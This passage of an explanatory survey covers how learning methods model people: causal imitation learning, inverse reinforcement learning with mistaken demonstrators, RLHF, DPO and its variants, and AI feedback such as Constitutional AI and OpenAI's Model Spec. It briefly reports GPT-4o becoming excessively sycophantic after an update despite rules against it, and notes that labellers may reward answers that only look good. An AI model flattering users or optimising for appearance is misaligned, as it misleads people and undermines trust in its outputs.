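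The same thing can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts the correction that there are tacos, and offers cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The word "cheeseburgers" is good evidence that the restaurant sells them if staff who knew the menu wrote it, but not if the model generated it by guessing. The hidden fact here is the menu, but it could also be the writer's intention or emotional state, or the condition of a user whom the writer had in view (a later section covers this last case).

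### Treating actions as interventions

The remedy follows from writing down what the imitator should believe. Let θ stand for the hidden fact. A cloned policy with access to the whole history behaves as though

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(next situation | situation, action, θ) × Π π_expert(action | situation, θ).

The last product represents the evidence that past actions give about θ. Ortega and colleagues remove it for the imitator's own actions and keep the rest. In causal terms, the imitator treats its actions as interventions, written do(a), which can affect the future but give no information about what was already true. It then acts as the expert would, averaged over the values of θ it still considers possible. In the slot-machine example, the imitator tries different machines at first and settles on the best one as the payouts come in.

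Doing this takes more than predicting behaviour well. Someone has to know the causal order of events, because the choice of box would be evidence of where the prize is if opening a box caused the prize to appear in it. The imitator must also distinguish its own actions from other people's. Finally, it needs a way to separate the expert's choices from the workings of the world, since ordinary cloning learns only their combined effect.

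An expert who is available during training can supply the missing information. The learner acts, the expert (who knows θ) says what they would have done at that point, and the training loss compares the learner's prediction with the expert's answer. This closely resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger becomes less important as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but self-delusion can occur even when the learner predicts perfectly.

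Fixed recordings don't allow this. Once the learner picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have followed, and a recording that does begin with the learner's action may come from a day with a different θ. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings alone can suffice if θ stays fixed throughout each demonstration, every situation and action recurs infinitely often, and there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length. In their practical method, which requires less, the learner explores the environment, learns to infer θ from how the environment responds, and uses that skill to fill in θ for the expert's recordings.

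### When ignoring the hidden state is harmless

If the imitator can see θ, it learns nothing about θ from its own action, so treating actions as evidence or as interventions leads to the same prediction. Confusing the two also does little harm if θ soon becomes apparent, for instance because the wheels start to slip.

In between, the damage depends on how much the expert's choices reveal compared with the environment. The slot-machine imitator became more confident after losing because the factor for the expert's choices was 6 and the factor for the payouts was only 3. If the expert played the best machine 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%, the factor for choices would be about 1.7. A loss would then lower the imitator's belief from 20% to about 13%, which is still too high. Vuorio and colleagues expect the largest delusions when the expert is fully predictable and the environment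 is noisy, or when the hidden fact always affects the expert but shows up in the environment only in some places.

Hidden causes can also mislead an imitator that never consults its own past actions, and separate research on causal imitation examines which observations are safe to copy from. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a graphical test under which, roughly, imitation is possible if the imitator observes a set of variables that blocks every path between action and outcome except the action's own effect. The paper also constructs a case where imitation fails. In that case, everything the imitator observes is a scrambled combination of hidden bits, and the two possible outcomes are equally likely whatever it does.

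Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested imitation learning on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert, itself a trained program, sensed which way the robot was facing. The imitators had only a compass, which hidden gusts of wind disturbed. During training, the compass reading was correlated with the expert's turns, partly because the wind influenced both. In the medium-sized maze, the expert reached the goal 88% of the time. After the wind pattern changed, four standard methods that used the compass never reached the goal. Without the compass, the same four methods succeeded between 74% and 91% of the time, although plain cloning and one other method did much worse in larger mazes.

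Testing under the original wind could not have revealed the problem, because the methods that used the compass scored about as well there as the others, and sometimes better. Ignoring the confounder was harmless while conditions stayed the same, but a developer who tests only under training conditions has no warning of when it will become harmful. Tagor and colleagues also had to know the causal diagram in advance to leave out the compass, and that is easier to know for a simulator they built than for a human demonstrator.

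Other researchers use instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics, instead of the diagram. An instrument is something that shifts the situation the expert faces, is unrelated to the hidden disturbance, and affects the expert's action only through that situation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the earlier history of the trajectory as the instrument. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, also separates what the expert knew from noise. The imitator should try to recover the expert's knowledge from the history and ignore the noise. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose a test for finding a valid instrument when disturbances last for several steps. Shao cautions that real data may not meet the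 strong assumptions that such methods often need.

### Inferring why

Inverse reinforcement learning makes a more explicit claim about the person. It assumes that they were pursuing a reward, and asks which reward would make their actions likely. The usual likelihood comes from the maximum-entropy approach of Brian Ziebart and colleagues, which applies the Boltzmann choice rule at every step with β = 1:

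π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γ V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′.

Q is the value of taking action a now and choosing in the same noisy way afterwards, and s′ is the resulting situation. V is a softened maximum of the Q-values in s, which gives the value of being in s before choosing an action. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, V is about 2.31. To fit a reward, the algorithm starts with an initial r, computes Q and V, sums Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrated steps to get the log-probability of the demonstrations, and adjusts r to increase that log-probability.

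When each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, each step's log-probability is r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). If V is 0 at the end of the task, adding up the steps cancels every V except V(s₀), so the probability of a whole trajectory is exp(G(ξ) − V(s₀)). This matches the earlier treatment of a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown.

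The demonstrator's beliefs enter the formula for Q through its expectation over what each action will lead to. Standard methods compute this expectation with the true probabilities, which assumes that the demonstrator knew them. A mistaken demonstrator will then seem to have wanted the result of their mistake. This may not matter for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model that treats the smoking as a preference may predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

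### Inferring beliefs along with goals

Cognitive scientists study how people make the same inference about each other. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described it as inverse planning, in which an observer assumes that a person plans sensibly towards a goal and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the person's actions. Their 2011 model infers beliefs and desires jointly. An observer has to infer both together because walking up to a closed noodle shop is evidence of liking noodles only if the person thought the shop was open.

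Evans and colleagues extended the approach to people who hold false beliefs and abandon their plans. Their model discounts a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives. The model covers both "naive" planners, who don't foresee such reversals, and "sophisticated" planners, who do. The algorithm weights many combinations of beliefs, preferences, discounting, planner type and noise by how well each explains the observed actions.

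The test cases were short walks through a grid of restaurants. In one, the walker heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, as a naive planner might. In another, the walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's explanations with those of human volunteers:

- When 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had preferred the café before, they gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
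- When 71 people knew neither of these things and wrote their own explanations, false beliefs and simple preferences came up more often than temptation. For both walks, the algorithm's three leading kinds of explanation were the same as the volunteers'.
- When 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café. The algorithm gave this a probability of 59%, while a version without inconsistent planning inferred a preference for doughnuts.

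The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the volunteers may have been evenly split. An even split would still differ greatly from the result of counting visits, which favours doughnuts two to one. A bigger limitation is that the walkers were fictional. The experiments show that the algorithm interprets behaviour much as people do, but not whether either interpretation is right, because there were no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as the standard.

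Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied real demonstrators and a different kind of false belief. They assume that a person acts almost optimally for the world as they imagine it, but is wrong about what their actions do. The method keeps the maximum-entropy formulas but replaces the true probabilities of each outcome with the ones the person imagines. It first estimates these from tasks whose goals the researchers know, then uses them to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

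In one simulation, a user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the direction buttons scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treated the resulting wandering as intentional and inferred the wrong reward. The new method inferred what the user thought each button did, and recovered an accurate reward. In another simulation, the user ignored inertia and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly estimated that the user believed objects stop as soon as nobody pushes them.

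Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. The method estimated from their unassisted play that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistance inferred from each key press where the player expected the craft to move, then fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the craft had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

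These results only indirectly support the estimate of what players believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft might be easier to land even for someone with a perfect grasp of the physics. The study had no condition that only slowed the game down. Reddy and colleagues mention another explanation for the mismatch: people may understand the physics well enough but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much mental effort.

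The method also depends on tasks with known goals. With demonstrations of a single task, an algorithm can fit any behaviour with a model in which the person expects every button to take them straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore trained on many tasks, 49 in the grid and nine in *Lunar Lander*. In the grid they also tried a variant of an earlier algorithm that estimates the reward and the imagined physics together, without known goals. It did better than chance but much worse than their method. They connect this result to a theorem about separating goals from rationality, which a later section covers.

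## People as labellers in RLHF and DPO

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so developers of language models usually follow supervised fine-tuning with a second stage, in which labellers compare models' responses. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a data set of people's feedback on chatbots. A person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record why. It may have been because the answer was correct, or only because it sounded more careful.

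RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) are widely used methods for training on people's preference labels. They are implemented quite differently, but both usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of the labeller.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts with a fine-tuned language model, the reference policy π_ref. For each prompt x, this model writes two responses and a labeller picks the better one. The result is a data set of triples (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser.

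The developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x, y). It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes

−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term inside the logarithm is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1, so the loss is smallest when the scores make the labellers' choices most probable under that rule. Using a single β for everyone assumes that all labellers are equally reliable on every prompt.

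In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it preserves variety, since without it the policy might produce only a single high-scoring answer. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps.

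### Removing the reward model

DPO rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Now define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

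λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best policy. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r(y)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and there Z cancels:

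r(y_w) − r(y_l) = λ log[π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − λ log[π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)].

Rafailov and colleagues put the right-hand side into the reward model's loss and trained the policy on it directly. The DPO loss is

−Σ log σ(λ log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

DPO uses λ log(π/π_ref) as the reward, and researchers call this the implicit reward. Training requires no separate reward model and no new samples from the policy.

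DPO represents the reward differently but keeps the same function σ, and with it the assumption about how a labeller turns reward into a choice. Both losses weight their examples in the same way. If the current rewards put the labelled winner ahead by d, the pair affects the next update in proportion to σ(−d), which is 0.12 for d = 2 and 0.88 for d = −2. The pairs where the rewards most strongly contradict the label therefore count most. This is sensible when the rewards are wrong, but it gives the same heavy weight to a label from someone who clicked the wrong button or overlooked an error.

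### What comparisons identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal if labellers really followed the Boltzmann rule. As *When Your AIs Deceive You* puts the result, the comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to an additive constant. The reason is that each choice probability corresponds to exactly one gap in return. If labellers choose A over B with probability p, then

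G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) log[p / (1 − p)].

These gaps determine the return of every trajectory up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. For chatbots, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. The rewards of individual steps can stay ambiguous, because different ways of dividing reward among a trajectory's steps can produce the same ranking.

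Data could contradict the rule. If A beats B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C 75% of the time (3 to 1), then A should beat C with odds of 12 to 1, or about 92% of the time. If labellers chose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of returns would fit all three results.

Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the options, but one who follows the Boltzmann rule errs more often when the gap in value between two options is smaller, so the algorithm can infer the sizes of the gaps from the error rates. The sizes matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. For example, knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C doesn't settle whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C.

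This makes the result fragile. Skalse and colleagues warn that it relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that real data are unlikely to match the assumed process perfectly. When labellers err because they are tired, the gaps partly reflect their tiredness. When they see only part of what happened, their comparisons may identify how good a trajectory looks instead of how good it is. DPO shares this problem, which a later section covers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also questions whether people judge a clip by its summed rewards. They may instead judge it by how far it falls short of the best available behaviour, a possibility that a later section also covers.

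### One split, several explanations

Suppose that 1,000 labellers compare responses A and B, and 800 choose A. With d = r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

−0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d).

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, which means d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The best policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by exp(d/λ) = 4^(1/λ). With λ = 1, the factor is 4, so if the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, the trained policy gives A four times as often as B, which matches the labellers' split. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 4^10, or about a million, and the trained policy almost never gives B. A policy that exactly minimises the DPO loss has the same odds.

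Only the numbers 800 and 200 enter this calculation. At least four different situations could produce them:

| What happened | What the labellers want | Result of giving A almost every time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds A slightly better and picks it four times in five | A, by a small margin | Users rarely see an answer that is nearly as good |
| 600 people read carefully and pick A; the other 400 click at random and split evenly | A, possibly by a wide margin | Users get the clearly better answer |
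| 800 people strongly prefer A and 200 strongly prefer B | It depends on the person | A fifth of people almost never get the answer they want |
| A contains a false claim; the 200 who notice it pick B | B, if they knew | Users almost always get the false claim |

Raising λ would make the policy more cautious by the same amount in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other information. Asking the same people again would help to separate mild preference from firm disagreement, because people with a mild preference change their answers more often than people with a strong view. Questions with known answers could identify the people who click at random, and a fact-check could expose the false claim. A data set that records only winners and losers leaves out all of this information. Collecting one label for each of many similar pairs doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because the reward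 model then estimates the split across the group of pairs.

### Changing the assumption about the labeller

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry model with one based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the median person valued a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 z^0.88. By this formula, a gain of about $250 offsets a loss of $100.

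KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) uses single ratings instead of comparisons. A labeller marks each response as desirable or undesirable. Write u for log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and u₀ for the average of u over the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence. The method assigns a response the value

w₁ σ(k(u − u₀)) if it is desirable, and w₂ σ(k(u₀ − u)) if it is undesirable,

and trains the policy to maximize the average value. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent the relative importance of gains and losses, and k controls how quickly the value levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the S-shaped σ because the original power formula makes training numerically unstable.

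KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its data came from splitting each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable response. It could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. *MR-Align* (2025), which describes a method for making reasoning models more factual, cites KTO's tolerance of unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels.

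Results like these measure the quality of the trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about the psychology of labellers. In another experiment in the KTO paper, a simplified version of PPO that gave every winner a reward of +1 and every loser −1 did as well as DPO on all but the largest of seven models. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the shape of the loss, whether or not it describes people accurately.

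KTO adds a reference point and loss aversion to the human model. But the reference point comes from the policy's average rather than from what the labeller expected, and a labeller who has read only one answer can't know that average. Developers choose the weights without measuring anyone's loss aversion. KTO still doesn't model the labeller's beliefs or attention. It also distinguishes poorly between degrees of agreement. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, if more than half of labellers approve of a response, the loss keeps falling as the policy makes that response more likely. An approval rate of 95% pushes the policy harder than one of 80%, but towards the same extreme.

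Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses a different weakness. Under Bradley–Terry, the estimated reward gap between two responses grows without limit as the share of people choosing one of them approaches 100%. If only three people compare the responses and all choose the same one, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and no value of λ can keep the policy near its starting point. IPO drops the conversion from choice probabilities to rewards. It maximizes the probability that the policy's response wins a comparison, minus the usual KL penalty.

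In the 80% example, suppose the opposing response is equally likely to be A or B, and a response wins half the time against itself. A then wins (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 65% of the time and B wins 35%. IPO multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(0.3/λ), where 0.3 is the difference between these win rates. This factor is 1.35 for λ = 1 and about 20 for λ = 0.1, compared with 4 and about a million for DPO. Under IPO, even a unanimous vote for A gives a factor of only about 150 at λ = 0.1.

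IPO therefore makes the policy less sensitive to a few lopsided votes. It does this by assuming less about the person, and it models nothing new about their internal state. If 80% of votes favour a response because labellers missed an error in it, IPO still raises the odds of that response.

Bradley–Terry also rules out cycles. Suppose labellers choose response A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. No three rewards can reproduce these choices, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. One person might produce such a cycle by judging accuracy in one pair, clarity in the next and tone in the third. Lambert says that reward models at best compress many dimensions of preference into one number. Cycles can also arise when developers pool labels from people who disagree, which a later section covers.

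Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows for cycles in preferences. It trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one a labeller would choose. It then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues mention an older name for such a policy, the von Neumann winner. In the cycle above, this policy produces each of the three responses a third of the time. Any single response beats the policy exactly half the time, because it wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival, a third with the other, and half with itself.

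Nash learning also allows a person's judgement of a response to depend on the alternative. It leaves out the reasons for each choice, so it still treats a choice based on a false belief as a preference. With only two responses, preferences can't form a cycle, and Nash learning with the same KL penalty turns the 80% split into the same odds as IPO.

### Where RLHF and DPO differ

RLHF and DPO model people in the same way. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods also produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, the policy class contains the best policy, and training finds the exact optimum. They then tested whether this holds in practice by training language models to summarize text.

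Both versions in the experiment used the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same human comparisons. The offline version trained on the comparisons directly. The online version first used them to train a separate reward model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected summaries in a new comparison. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online version's summaries. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any further human labels.

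The fresh samples can't have supplied new information about what people want, because their labels came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. The amount of data doesn't explain the gain either, because the results barely improved when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training.

The limited coverage of the data explains some of the gap. The DPO loss depends only on the probability of each preferred response in the data set relative to the rejected one. The loss can fall even as both become less likely, which shifts probability to other responses that labellers may never have judged. The KL penalty in RLHF can limit this shift because it applies to the responses the policy currently generates. But Swamy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

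*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the mix of comparisons can affect DPO's result even if labellers follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the data are unlimited. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy gives each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the second, the best response, less likely.

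Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first response and the third. Labellers choose the first 73% of the time, and with λ = 1 DPO fits this by setting θ close to 1. The probabilities of the three responses become about 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF can use the few remaining comparisons to learn that the second response is best, and then moves θ the other way. IPO fails too, because its loss also gives the most weight to the most frequent comparison. Real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but there are far more possible responses. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that adds variables to the loss so that the policy need not absorb the whole mismatch. It outperformed ordinary DPO in their tests on language models.

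Generalization also seems to matter. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, separate reward models were better than DPO's implicit reward at predicting held-out comparisons and picking out good summaries. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already reported a similar difference for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning to judge first would narrow the search to policies that do well under some fairly simple standard. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

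In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found evidence against one version of this explanation, that the implicit reward is less accurate because the same language model also has to learn to write good responses. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly better than a separate reward model, even though the language model could not generate a single correct route.

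Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the exact words of a response. They trained models on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, with agreement as the winner. Both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked agreement higher only about 2% of the time. A labeller usually prefers an answer for its meaning, but the label doesn't record that, so which features the model rewards depends on how it generalizes. But the implicit reward did as well or better when Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code.

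Which method works better also depends on what each network can represent. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy. The reverse holds when the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model, they weakened each network in turn by freezing some of its layers, and the results matched the theory. They suggest this explains why DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original tests, where the reward model was fairly weak.

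Shi and colleagues expect RLHF to do better than DPO when data is limited, even if the reward model and the policy are both adequate networks. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time and so has to learn how well the response is likely to turn out from each point. What the policy has to learn can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple. In a two-token task they constructed, only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error of the best reward-learning method shrinks roughly as k log(d)/n, and that of DPO as d/n. Ignoring constants, if 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Real preferences may not be this sparse, but in tests with 1,000 to 9,000 human comparisons, separate reward models also learned more from small data sets than DPO did.

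## People as authors of rules in AI feedback

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of comparisons, none of which records why the labeller preferred one response. In AI feedback, a few people write down general principles in advance, and a language model applies them to each pair of responses. The later steps of training stay much the same, but the result depends on how a model interprets what those people wrote.

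### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant, without any human labels about harm, to turn down harmful requests and explain why. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language and called the list a constitution.

In the first stage, a model criticizes and revises its own answers. The researchers start with an assistant trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt meant to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking. The researchers repeat these steps,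 drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the final answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A language model then receives a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, both responses and one of the principles, and its answer becomes a preference label. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and continued as in RLHF. People therefore still judged helpfulness case by case, and the model judged only harm.

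Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of this gain probably came from a change in what the developers asked for. The older assistant had learned to be evasive because its labellers rewarded evasive answers, whereas the evaluators in the new study had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Still, one attraction of the method is how easily developers can make such a change. They can edit a sentence in the constitution and generate new labels, while RLHF would need people to label everything again.

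### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested AI labels against human labels on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues had not done. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They asked a large version of the language model PaLM 2 which of two responses was better, and used the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2" as the label. The order of the responses affected the model's choice, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then used the labels to train a much smaller PaLM 2.

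Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those of a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Evaluators had no significant preference between the two trained policies when comparing them directly. On prompts meant to test harmlessness, they rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels, and 64% from the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

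They also tried removing the reward model, which can become out of date as the policy changes. Instead, a language model scored each response from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's in 74% of comparisons, even though the scoring model was no larger than the policy.

These results measure how much people liked the outputs, so they don't show whether the AI labels reflect the same reasons as the human ones. The labels also mean different things. A label of 80% for response A is the share of people's choices when humans do the labelling, but with an AI judge it is the probability that one model assigns to the answer "A". The Bradley–Terry loss turns both into the same reward gap, so a model's uncertainty about what the question means has the same effect as a mild human preference.

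### From ten principles to long specifications

By 2026 developers were using AI feedback for much more than replacing human comparisons. Lambert describes how they began using language models as judges to evaluate systems, and then to grade responses against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) in tasks where no program can check the result. Liu and colleagues report 2026 research on using a small number of good human labels to correct plentiful but biased AI labels.

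The written rules have grown too. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and the eighth in October 2026. The company trains its models to follow the document, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Microsoft published its own rulebook in September, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Anthropic still has a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes that constitution as concerned with character and virtue, and OpenAI's document as relying on principles and rules of action.

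OpenAI also uses a language model to check whether other models comply with its Model Spec. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, a conversation, and the response to be judged. To test the grading rubrics, OpenAI wrote hypothetical responses, had people label each one as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the verdicts reached using the rubrics. When they differed, reviewers considered whether the mistake was in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it, or the human label.

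A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, because developers also train the model on other feedback. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic (discussed in a later section), even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI said the update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback.

### The human model inside the judge

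In AI feedback, a small number of people write the principles and limits before training, without seeing the conversations or meeting the users these will apply to. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a larger group develop future ones.

In the notation of the first section, P(f | w, b, o), the feedback f is now a text. No one specifies how likely its authors were to write that text given what they wanted and believed. The judging model fills the gap with whatever it has learned about what people mean by such words. It also has to fill in what the user wants, because few principles can be applied without knowing that. If x is the request, c the principle and g the user's goal, one can write its verdict as

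P(A over B | x, c) = Σ P(g | x) × P(A over B | x, c, g), summed over the possible goals.

The judge does not have to calculate this sum explicitly. The formula separates the judge's guess about the user, P(g | x), from its application of the principle, and only the principle is written down.

Take the request "What are some popular shoplifting methods?" and the principle "Choose the response that helps the user most without helping anyone commit a crime". Response A lists common methods and response B declines. If the user runs a shop and wants to know what to look out for, the principle favours A. If the user plans to steal, it favours B. Suppose a judge would choose A 95% of the time for a shopkeeper and 5% of the time for a thief:

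| Judge's guess that the user is a shopkeeper | Probability that it labels A as better | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | +1.8 |
| 30% | 32% | −0.75 |

The two judges apply the same principle to the same request in the same way, yet they train policies in opposite directions. A human labeller would have to guess too, but different labellers might guess differently. A single judging model will tend to make the same guess every time, so generating more labels won't correct a wrong guess. A later section covers how accurately language models predict what people think and want.

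When a user asks about shoplifting methods without saying why, it might be best to ask them, but a comparison of two responses can reward this only if one of them does it. Authors can also write part of the human model into the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes an example in which a user says they run a small shop before asking about shoplifting methods, and it labels a refusal as the wrong response. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could misuse advice on deterring shoplifters, but classed this as misuse by a person, which its usage policies cover, rather than misbehaviour by the model. A judge following this example would take the stated purpose at face value, but the example doesn't help when the user states no purpose.

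### Prohibitions and preferences as evidence

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that Constitutional AI works because its rules mostly concern what a model should not do. Cheng considers what people reject more reliable evidence than what they prefer. The paper offers no new experiments, so its argument depends on its premises and how well they explain earlier results.

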